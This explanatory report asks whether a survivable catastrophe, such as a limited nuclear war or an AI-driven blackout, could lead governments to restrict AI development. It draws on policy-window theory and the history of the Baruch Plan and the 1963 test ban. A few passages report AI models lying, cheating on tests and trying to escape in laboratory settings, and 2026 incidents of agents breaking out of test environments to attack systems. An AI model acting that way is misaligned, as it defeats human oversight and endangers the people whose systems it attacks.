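# Could a limited nuclear war, or another disaster the world survives, lead governments to restrict AI development?

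## What the question asks and how crises are thought to change policy

In debates over artificial intelligence (AI), a warning shot is an event short of human extinction that makes many people take a larger danger of the same kind seriously. The larger danger is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental work and that its makers might fail to control. Some researchers doubt that governments will restrain the companies working towards it before something goes badly wrong.

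Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has passed on a blunt version of this view. According to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he told the Indian broadcaster's AI summit that nearly all the heads of leading AI companies admit an enormous risk to humanity. He said one of them, whom he did not name, thought the outlook so grim that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", since governments would then regulate. This secondhand account of one executive's fears is very little evidence of how governments behave.

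In an interview that the *Guardian* published on 3 November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work behind today's neural networks, predicted an AI "Chernobyl" that year or the next and said it "may be enough to make people really pay attention". He had in mind an AI-powered attack on electricity generation, according to Landymore (2026), *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*. Khaama Press reports a second possibility from the same interview, an outage that disrupts the financial system for a week. According to NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon*, when Hinton was asked who would pay attention, he answered "World leaders other than Trump", which is a large exception because so many of the leading AI companies are American.

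Hinton repeated the forecast later that month in an interview with the British programme Channel 4 News (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). The Bulgarian site Dir.bg, in *"Кръстникът на AI": Все още сме нямали AI-Чернобил. Но той ще дойде*, reports that he compared the AI incident at the software company Hugging Face earlier in 2026 to the Three Mile Island reactor accident, as a warning of something worse. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, in *На нас чекає свій Чорнобиль*, cites an October 2026 Axios report that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, are preparing for a first AI disaster that would push the authorities to impose strict limits. The usual scenario is a cyberattack on banks, the internet, or power and water supplies, which the specialists Axios consulted expected within six to twelve months.

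The claim that a disaster is necessary for regulation is different from the claim that a disaster would be sufficient for it. NDTV paraphrases Russell as calling a disaster the only way to jolt world leaders, but the words it quotes from him do not go that far. Hinton's "may be enough" is a hedged claim about sufficiency. History is a fairly good test of sufficiency, because there have been many disasters and near-misses (events that could have become disasters but did not), and governments restricted the technology involved after only some of them.

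Neither man was talking about nuclear war. Nuclear war is the hardest version of the question because it would frighten people far more than a blackout but might have nothing to do with AI.

### What counts as a limited war, and what counts as a restriction

A limited nuclear conflict is a war in which states use nuclear weapons, from a single one up to roughly a hundred or two, and most states survive and keep functioning. Examples range from the use of one small warhead on a battlefield to an exchange in which India and Pakistan each fire fifty or a hundred. Even the top of this range would use less than two percent of the world's stockpile of about 12,000 warheads. "Limited" describes the number of weapons used and what survives, and a war at the top of the range could still kill tens of millions of people.

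A restriction on AI development is a binding rule that slows, caps or stops the building of more capable AI. Rules on how people use AI, such as a ban on faked intimate images, do not restrict its development.

Licensing is the mildest restriction with serious support. Hinton wants something like the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. According to *'We would have been better off never developing it'* in Tom's Guide, he would make companies show an independent authority, with good statistical evidence, that a model does more good than harm before they release it. He cites thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects, as a case where releasing first and suing afterwards was the wrong order. But his licence would apply only to release, so a company could still train a stronger model and use it in-house, for instance to help design the next one. Licensing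 would restrict development only if a company needed the licence before training, or if being unable to sell the model made training it a bad investment.

A cap on compute is stricter. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. Engineers estimate that training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per unit of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion units of text therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's AI Act already sets a threshold at 10²⁵ operations, but developers who exceed it only take on duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. A cap would make exceeding the threshold illegal. Regulators would also have to keep lowering the cap, because better algorithms get more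 capability out of the same number of operations.

The strictest restriction is a halt, which forbids any training meant to surpass frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Limits on data centres, the buildings that house the chips, are harder to classify. Tom's Guide cites a tally in which voters backed 37 measures to restrict data-centre development and one to let it expand. These votes are a sign of public feeling, but a local ban may just move the building to another county.

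Any of these would have to bind both the United States and China, because the companies nearest the frontier are in those two countries. A halt in only one would slow progress for a while and then give the other the lead. How serious that problem is depends on what the two governments believe. If each thinks that whoever builds superintelligence first will control it, each does best by racing whatever the other does, and neither has much reason to keep a promise to stop. If each thinks that superintelligence would escape its makers' control, whoever they are, neither gains by racing after the other has stopped, and each would prefer to stop provided the other does too. The remaining obstacle is then verification, which means checking that the other parties keep the agreement. A crisis could conceivably move governments from one belief to the other, but it would not by itself provide the inspectors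 or the method of counting chips needed for verification.

Hinton rejects the argument that the West must keep building AI in case China overtakes it, according to Dir.bg. In October 2026 he also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. They want the main rival states to adopt restrictions together and be able to check one another's compliance.

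### Three paths from a nuclear war to less AI

A nuclear war could leave the world with less AI by damaging the industry, by leading people to blame AI for the war and turn against it, or by reviving an old desire to put dangerous technology under international control. Each path depends on different conditions, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Frontier AI depends on chip factories, data centres, reliable electricity and investors willing to risk enormous sums, so a war that hit any of these would slow development even without a law. But the slowdown would last only as long as the damage, and governments might pay to shorten it. Damage could even weaken the other two paths, because regulating an industry in ruins is less urgent.

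People would blame AI for a nuclear war only if something linked the two, such as an automated warning system that reported missiles that did not exist. Much would then depend on attribution, which is the public and official judgement of what caused the war. Even if AI were blamed, the blame might extend only to its military use. A treaty keeping AI out of nuclear command would be a sensible response to such an accident, but it would not restrict the training of commercial models.

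The revival of international control would require the most from people, because if the war began over a border or an island, they would have to draw a conclusion about computer chips from the destruction of cities. Somebody would have to make that connection for them while governments were dealing with refugees, fallout and an armed enemy. Those governments might instead decide that they needed better AI for missile defence or intelligence. Whether fear of one technology carries over to another is an open question. Political scientists can explain more about the step before it, how any event leads to a law.

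### Policy windows and focusing events

The standard account comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three largely separate streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to believe need action. In the policy stream, specialists draft and debate proposals, often for years without attention from anyone in power. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. Major change becomes likely when someone joins all three during a policy window, a short period when a measure that was politically impossible can pass.

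Kingdon called the people who do this joining "policy entrepreneurs". They often already have a favourite solution and are waiting for a problem to attach it to. They have to act quickly once the window opens, because officials may soon feel they have dealt with the problem, news coverage may turn to other subjects, or the people in office may change. Sometimes a window closes because no one had a workable proposal.

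Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied focusing events, which are one of the things that open policy windows. *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at practically the same time. Outsiders then have a chance to influence the response, because defenders of the status quo have no time to agree on an explanation before the public learns of the event.

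Oil spills, one of Birkland's subjects, are an example. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had argued over oil-spill liability for more than a decade without passing a comprehensive law, so proposals already existed. The spill drew attention to the problem, and pictures of oil-soaked birds and otters changed the politics. The Oil Pollution Act followed in August 1990. It raised the liability of shipowners and required double hulls on new tankers. It did not limit how much oil anyone could ship, which is the kind of limit this report considers for AI.

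Examples of this sort persuade more than they should. Someone who starts from a famous law and looks back can usually find a disaster before it. But a forecast needs the share of disasters that were followed by a law, which could be much smaller than the share of laws that were preceded by a disaster.

In a 2021 *Nature Communications* paper, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*, Daniel Nohrstedt and three co-authors tested whether countries that suffered more or worse natural hazards, such as floods, storms and earthquakes, went on to improve their policies for reducing disaster risk. They studied 85 countries over eight years, counting hazard events and measuring deaths, economic losses and the number of people affected. They measured policy by the progress that governments reported under the Hyogo Framework for Action,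 a United Nations plan for 2005 to 2015. Their statistical models accounted for national income, the type of hazard, and each country's starting policy score, since a country that already scores high has little room to rise. They repeated the analysis with four baseline periods for measuring hazard impacts and with several policy indicators.

Neither the frequency nor the severity of hazards was generally associated with better policy. Some countries did make progress after disasters, but countries with similar exposure differed considerably in how much they improved.

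It is debatable how far this finding applies to AI. Governments graded themselves, eight years is short for some reforms, and an average over 85 countries can hide a rare shock that transformed one of them. Floods and storms are also familiar, whereas a nuclear detonation in war would be the first since 1945. On the other hand, no industry produces floods or earthquakes and lobbies to protect them, while a restriction on AI would cost some of the world's richest companies a great deal of money and might make a government lose its lead over a rival. Given the study, I would start by expecting that disasters do not change policy by themselves, and then ask what sets the exceptions apart.

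### When a warning shot works

In 2026, a group of researchers who favour an immediate halt to work on superintelligence proposed eight conditions that an event must meet to lead to effective action on AI.

| Condition | What it requires | How an event can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event has a fair chance of happening at all | Defenders get strong AI early and fix the weak points before an attack |
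| Timely | It comes while prevention is still possible | Relief work absorbs governments while AI development carries on |
| Visceral | People notice it and feel it | A 2015 cyberattack cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians, but only for hours, and made little lasting impression abroad |
| Sudden | The harm arrives over a short time | Armed robots spread through a war step by step, and people get used to each step |
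| Unexpected | It falls well outside what the audience thought plausible | Experts have predicted attacks on power grids for years |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI was materially involved, whether or not it was | Nobody can establish where a pandemic began |
| Followed by backlash | The event creates hostility to further AI development | People demand more AI as a defence |
| Response available | A well-formed, legitimate proposal exists and has well-placed advocates | Officials reach for whatever easy measure is to hand |

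Hinton's blackout does only moderately well on this list. It would be visceral. When criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, in 2021, the company shut its pipeline as a precaution, and the panic buying and queues for petrol made a far deeper impression than the more sophisticated Ukrainian attack. The blackout might not be surprising, since Hinton and others have spent months predicting it, and it might have to be very severe to change anyone's mind. It does worst on backlash, because AI companies already argue that defenders need the same abilities that help attackers, and if a hostile state were behind the blackout, much of the anger would be directed at that state.

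Even if each of the eight conditions is likely to hold, it may be unlikely that all of them will. If they were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of holding, all eight would hold only about 17 percent of the time (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). They are surely not independent, because a sudden event is more likely to be visceral, so the combined figure would be higher if each condition still had an 80 percent chance.

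The list itself calls for caution, partly because its proposers arrived at it by reasoning and did not test it on a set of past cases. They want a halt and count only action strong enough to prevent catastrophe as success, so they might see a licensing law as a failure even if others considered it a real restriction. "Followed by backlash" is also nearly the same as the outcome the list is supposed to predict. Whether a response is available depends on what people did beforehand, so the proposers left that question out when they graded particular scenarios. With those reservations, the same questions can be applied to older technologies by replacing AI with nuclear weapons or reactors and dropping "likely" for events that have already happened.

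### Whether to count on one

The researchers who compiled the list concluded that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response, and that nobody should wait for one. Others draw a more hopeful lesson from the same theory of policy windows. If the opportunity is brief and goes to whoever has a proposal ready, it makes sense to write the proposal now. The best-known version of this idea comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1982 that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change, and that what people do then depends on the ideas lying around.

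Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to frontier AI development, are much less hopeful about the effect of a crisis itself. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the idea that a big enough shock will bring the world to its senses "a fantasy". Their main argument is that a superintelligence that turned on humanity would not fail, so any disaster that people survive will almost certainly come from a much weaker system. People may then learn the wrong lesson. If a terrorist made a biological weapon with an AI's help, developers could say that the danger was bad actors all along and that they must hurry to build better defences. Or they could say that the AI was too stupid to see through the terrorist's tricks and that the solution is to build a smarter one.

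They also doubt that developers could learn much technically from a failure. After a fire killed the three crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable causes to the wiring, a leaky coolant line and the pure-oxygen cabin, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. The engineers could do this because they understood the spacecraft's parts. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers cannot trace the fault to a particular part, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. As for the public, If Anyone Builds It lists models that lied, cheated on tests and tried to escape in laboratory settings, and describes the world's response as "a collective shrug".

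That last piece of evidence is dated. The page is from August 2025, before the 2026 incidents in which, according to Landymore, AI agents broke out of their test environments and attacked government and corporate systems. The earlier signs were also mostly laboratory findings that hurt nobody, so people's indifference to them is weak evidence of how they would respond to a week without electricity. The argument about weak and strong systems is better, but it depends on how long AI takes to get from one to the other. If AI goes quickly from clumsy to unbeatable, no informative disaster can happen in between. If it is dangerous but still beatable for some years, an accident could point fairly directly to the larger danger. The 2026 break-ins look more like the second case.

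There is less disagreement about preparation than the rhetoric suggests, because Yudkowsky and Soares want it too. They cite the uncomfortable precedent of the United States overthrowing the government of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001, though Iraq had little to do with them. Some American officials had already wanted to overthrow it, and the attacks gave them an excuse. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence, provided people in governments around the world were ready. If that is right, even a nuclear war unconnected with AI might make it possible to restrict AI. But anyone with a plan could use such a crisis, and after a nuclear war the people with plans would include generals and companies who want more AI.

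## Hiroshima and the failed plan for international atomic control

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki on 9 August, killing well over 100,000 people. These are still the only uses of nuclear weapons in war, and only the United States had them at the time. Hardly anyone outside the laboratories and governments involved had known the bomb existed.

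Less than six months after Hiroshima, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed, at least on paper, to look for a way to get rid of the bomb. On 15 November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy. On 27 December the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers, meeting in Moscow, proposed a United Nations commission on the subject. The General Assembly created it on 24 January 1946 and instructed it to propose ways of removing atomic weapons from national arsenals.

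The American public was less sure what it wanted. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history that looks for lessons for AI, reports that in September 1945 about 70 percent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 percent thought the country could not keep it for long. In October, 67 percent wanted the main powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17 percent favoured international control through the UN Security Council.

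### An authority that would own the dangerous work

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, asked five consultants to figure out how international control might work. David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power company, chaired the group. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb, taught the others the science and did much of the drafting. After seven weeks they produced a report, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

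Barnard, Oppenheimer and the other consultants concluded unanimously in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) that a treaty outlawing the bomb, enforced by inspectors, would not work. Countries take most of the same steps whether they want atomic electricity or bombs. They mine and refine uranium, then either enrich it or use it in a reactor that makes plutonium. If all of this is legal, inspectors have to find out what each plant is really for and watch every stage at which somebody could divert material.

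That would take an enormous staff. The consultants cite an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single uranium-enrichment plant. The inspectors would need to understand the plant as well as its operators did, but few people with that knowledge would want to spend their careers checking other people's work. They would also have to question employees of every rank and keep track of where a country's scientists worked. The consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone. A country that suspected its neighbours of cheating would also have a strong reason to cheat.

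The solution relied on uranium being the only material found in nature in significant quantities that can sustain a chain reaction by itself, so whoever controls uranium controls the starting point of every bomb. The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors. Only the Authority would be allowed to do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still do safe work, such as medical research with radioactive tracers, under licence and with light inspection.

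Under an ordinary ban on nuclear weapons, a national uranium mine is legal, and inspectors have to prove that its ore is being used for bombs. Under the consultants' plan, the mine itself would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. This would make inspection easier, because a banned mine or reactor is much easier to detect than the secret purpose of a legal one. The consultants called such a violation a "red light", meaning that other countries would not have to wait for evidence that anyone was building a bomb.

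Owning the industry would also keep the Authority competent, because designing reactors would attract good scientists and help it know what to look for. An organisation that only policed others would soon fall behind the science and fail to recognise a new kind of plant. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries so that, if the system collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their soil, none would start far ahead of the others.

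A technical weakness of the plan was its assumption that the Authority could "denature" nuclear fuel by mixing in another isotope, a variant of the same element, so that the fuel would run a reactor but not make a bomb. On that assumption, the plan left part of the power industry in national hands. The consultants admitted that a country could undo denaturing with a major effort. The Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press statement from that April, shows that public doubts about denaturing had already led the government to call in the bomb project's leading scientists. Zaidi and Dafoe judge the hope placed in denaturing misguided. The consultants expected the reactors they had classed as safe to supply about half of all atomic power. Without denaturing, those reactors would have counted as dangerous, and the Authority would have had to own far more of the industry.

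The consultants also left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Acheson's committee stressed in its covering letter that the plan did not require the country to stop at the start.

### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present an American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, so he changed it. He presented the revised plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with his own plan.

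| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activities | The Authority owns and runs them all | The Authority owns or manages the most dangerous, but private firms keep much of the mining and refining | States keep them and promise not to make or use bombs |
| Violations | An unauthorised mine or plant is the warning, and other states act on it | Fixed punishments, which no country can veto | Each country punishes violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto stays |
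| American bombs | The United States gives up control at a late stage, with no date | Production stops and the bombs go once the control system is working | Every country destroys its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect |

In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch called punishment the heart of the matter. The UN Charter lets any of the Security Council's five permanent members block action, so a great power could veto its own punishment. Baruch thought there would be no time for debate, since a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year.

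This clause caused much trouble for little gain. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reports that delegates were privately calling it "unrealistic" almost at once. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann saw that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the other countries would either go to war over it or not, and no voting rule could decide that for them. But Baruch had told the public that the veto clause was essential, so he had little room to give it up.

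The order of concessions mattered more, because each side's plan required the other to give something up first. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step, while the United States still had its bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Under Baruch's plan, it would have had to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would have had to destroy its arsenal before it could be at all confident that the Soviet Union was not building one.

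Gromyko rejected the American plan outright on 24 July. The commission would decide by majority vote, and the majority was on the American side (Nuremberg Media, *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations*, 2021). In the final vote, at the end of December, ten countries voted for the plan and none against, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The abstentions ended the plan, because a system of world control without the Soviet Union would not have controlled the country Washington was worried about. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, neither side had changed its position in six months.

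### What the shock did produce

The most lasting American reform was a domestic law, the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, which put a new civilian commission in charge of the bomb programme that the army had run during the war. Scientists had campaigned hard for it against a rival bill that gave the military a much larger role. But civilian control did not limit how many bombs the programme could make, and the campaign for it may even have hurt the larger cause of international control. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, found that American scientists put far more energy into this fight in 1946 than into examining their government's plans for international control.

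Hiroshima also led to an arms race. The Soviet Union sped up its bomb project, Britain restarted its own, and American work continued throughout the negotiations. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. The Soviet Union's first bomb test, in August 1949, surprised most American planners, and the United States responded by developing the hydrogen bomb.

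Nobody tried again to put the world's atomic industry under a single owner, and international control survived only in a much weaker form. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) traces it from the UN commission, which closed in 1952, to the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, whose "partial measures" were meant to slow the spread of weapons.

### Why a near-perfect warning shot failed

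If we substitute nuclear weapons for AI, Hiroshima meets most of the eight conditions for an effective warning shot very well. The destruction was sudden and horrifying, and almost nobody had expected it. It was timely, since only one country had the bomb, and that country had only about seven even at the end of 1946. The cause was clear because the American government announced what it had done. A detailed response with powerful advocates was ready within eight months.

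The response may have come slightly late. News of Soviet atomic spies broke in February 1946, before the consultants had finished, and American support for cooperation fell. By the time Baruch spoke, The Spectator (1946) was describing the "first shock of horror" as ten months old and urging people to keep the question before the public.

The case falls short mainly on backlash. The bomb horrified many people, but governments also wanted it more than before. General Leslie Groves, who had led the American project, told Congress in January 1946 that without an enforceable world ban, "we must have the best, the biggest and the most". Stalin drew much the same conclusion. The United States had also just won a war with the bomb, so the American public saw it as a source of safety as well as danger.

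Historians disagree about why the negotiations failed. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning there were more than enough obstacles to prevent an agreement, and doubt that clearer thinking or better diplomacy would have produced one. They admit that this is a single case and that they know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

One explanation for the plan's failure is that Stalin would have built a bomb whatever anyone offered him. After August 1945 he was fully committed to building one, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain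 that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945, which would mean that the plan failed largely because of Stalin himself.

Shane Maddock, another historian, blames Washington. In *Nuclear Apartheid* (2010) he describes the Baruch Plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy", designed for the Soviets to refuse. Zaidi and Dafoe do not go that far about Baruch's original intentions, but they agree that he and his team preferred no deal to a softer one. The team saw little danger in failing to reach a deal, because Groves was predicting that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. In December 1945 he also claimed that a secret American-led purchasing scheme controlled 97 percent of the world's uranium output. Secrecy rules had kept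 better-informed scientists from challenging him. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime research, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

Maddock's account explains the veto clause and American inflexibility rather well, but it does not show that a sincere offer would have succeeded. Even the consultants' original plan would have let the United States keep its bombs while the Soviet Union opened its territory to foreign geologists.

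Inspection was dangerous for the Soviet Union because a system open enough to reassure Washington would also have shown the American air force where to find Soviet bomb factories. American generals, including Curtis LeMay, were arguing for force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and a January 1946 war plan listed 17 Soviet cities as targets. More accurate American intelligence about Soviet progress might have strengthened the generals' argument, so it would not obviously have led to peace.

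The two sides disagreed over timing for the same reason. If inspection came first, the United States could map Soviet sites and then leave the agreement with its bombs, while the Soviet Union could refuse inspectors if disarmament came first. Taking small steps would have reduced the risk at each step, but not equally for both sides. If the deal collapsed, American engineers would still know how to build more bombs, but the Soviet Union could not take back the secrets it had revealed.

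These explanations overlap more than they compete. Stalin wanted a bomb partly because Truman had one, and in a recollection quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe, Gromyko gave Stalin's view as "Truman would not give up atomic weapons". The plan's failure is therefore best explained by the fact that only the United States had the bomb. The two governments distrusted each other, and no order of concessions would have kept both safe if the other cheated. Hiroshima made this worse by showing the power of the weapon that the Soviet Union lacked.

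This suggests that the prospects for an AI agreement depend partly on how far apart the rivals are when a crisis comes. A government with a long lead may think it doesn't need an agreement, and one that is far behind may think any freeze would keep it behind permanently. Rough equality might help, but perhaps less than it did with nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a country gains little from more warheads once it can be sure of striking back, while AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being worthwhile.

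In *Cold War to Code War* (2024), the campaign group ControlAI instead attributes the failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and calls what they would give up in arms control "largely symbolic". That is hard to accept for 1946, when the Soviet Union would have had to reveal where its plants were. ControlAI's case for building up verification first is stronger, and the consultants' red light is still the most useful idea for it. If any large unlicensed cluster of AI chips were illegal, inspectors would not have to guess what its owners were training. But uranium had few other uses in 1946, whereas AI chips now do much ordinary commercial work, so an authority that owned all of them would be taking over a large part of the economy.

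## The Castle Bravo accident, the Cuban Missile Crisis and the test ban

The United States and the Soviet Union first accepted a binding limit on their own nuclear testing in August 1963, seventeen years after the Baruch Plan and nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. That limit is the best historical case for the view that fear can bring rivals to agree. But the demand for a test ban began long before the crisis, with the Castle Bravo accident.

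### Castle Bravo and the Lucky Dragon

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The designers had predicted a yield of five or six megatons, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). The bomb yielded 15 megatons, about a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The designers had expected one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel to add almost nothing to the explosion, but it added a great deal.

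*The Bravo Accident*, an account of the test, attributes the fallout to an unexpected shift in the wind, but also records that forecasters had downgraded the outlook to "unfavorable" during the night. The task force moved its ships 50 miles further out and went ahead with the test. Radioactive debris fell on 239 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and the 23 crew members of a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*.

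The fishermen were sick by the time they reached port two weeks later, and one, the radio operator Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Inspectors also found radioactive tuna in Japanese markets, so the test had become a problem for people in Japan who ate fish, thousands of miles from the explosion.

On 2 April India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on tests while the powers went on discussing disarmament. His proposal separated testing from disarmament, which the 1946 plans had not done, so a country could stop testing without giving up any bombs or opening its factories to inspection.

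More than 30 million people in Japan had signed petitions against nuclear weapons by the summer of 1955. Elsewhere, people worried about strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions that behaves like calcium and was turning up in milk and children's bones. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, denied that they harmed anyone's health, though its own studies raised doubts. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts this from declassified documents. It cites a 2001 government study that tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

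Bravo produced the backlash that Hiroshima had not. The fallout came from peacetime testing and reached the testing countries' own children, so the obvious demand for people who feared it was to stop the tests.

Governments were slow to meet that demand. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, most of them after Bravo. President Eisenhower was personally interested in a halt, partly because of how testing made his country look. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", he told his National Security Council in May 1954. But the head of the Atomic Energy Commission and senior Pentagon officials thought tests kept the United States ahead, and Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule them.

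### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced it was stopping its nuclear tests, which put pressure on the United States to do the same. By then Eisenhower had scientific advisers who thought a ban might be verifiable. He, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed to send scientists to Geneva to find out.

The scientists concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. All three governments hurried through final tests that autumn before the moratorium began.

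The negotiations for a permanent ban soon stalled over underground tests. Instruments of the time could not always distinguish the tremors of an underground explosion from those of a small earthquake. The United States held that inspectors had to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors each year, according to the LBJ Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), a declassified official history. Soviet negotiators answered that each country's own instruments were enough.

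Both sides also had non-technical reasons for their positions on inspections. Eisenhower liked inspections partly because they would open up Soviet society to outsiders. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Much the same fear had made inspection unacceptable to Stalin.

The two sides came fairly close to an agreement in the spring of 1960. They agreed in outline to ban every kind of test except small underground ones, which they would suspend. They left the number of inspections and the length of the suspension for a summit in Paris that May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the chance of a deal disappeared.

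The moratorium lasted another sixteen months, without a treaty or inspectors. The Soviet Union ended it on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and that October exploded a 50-megaton bomb, more than three times as powerful as Bravo. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks and atmospheric tests the next spring. Seven years after Bravo, most of the world opposed testing, but the two countries were testing faster than ever, with more than 200 tests between them in 1961 and 1962.

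### October 1962

In mid-October 1962 an American spy plane photographed missile sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island on 22 October and demanded that Khrushchev remove the missiles. American generals prepared air strikes and an invasion.

War was probably closest on Saturday 27 October. A Soviet air-defence crew in Cuba shot down a U-2 without asking Moscow, killing the pilot. Kennedy's advisers had planned to bomb the launch site if this happened, but he chose to wait. He did not know that Soviet troops on the island had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion.

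The same day, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. One crew member later said that the captain, who had lost contact with Moscow and thought a war might have begun, ordered the torpedo readied before his fellow officer Vasili Arkhipov and others calmed him down. Historians disagree about how close he came to firing.

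Another U-2, on a routine flight near the North Pole, strayed over Soviet territory. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and the American fighters that went to protect it carried nuclear missiles.

Neither leader had ordered any of these things. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

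### Three agreements

The first agreement after the crisis, reached on 20 June 1963, set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. It is also the one that most clearly resulted from the crisis, during which one of Khrushchev's letters had taken nearly twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full. The hotline cost almost nothing and did not limit any weapons.

The test ban took longer. At the end of 1962 Khrushchev suggested that he might accept two or three inspections a year. American officials had come down from 20 to between eight and ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The sides were only a few inspections apart, but they also had not agreed on how inspectors would work, and the talks failed again. Until late spring 1963 Khrushchev also refused any treaty that left underground tests legal.

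Secret letters between the leaders helped break the deadlock, as did a speech by Kennedy on 10 June 1963 calling for an end to Cold War hostility. Khrushchev called it the best speech by an American president since Roosevelt. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and agreed on a text within two weeks. They left underground tests out of the ban and dropped the question of inspections. Their governments signed the treaty on 5 August, and it took effect on 10 October.

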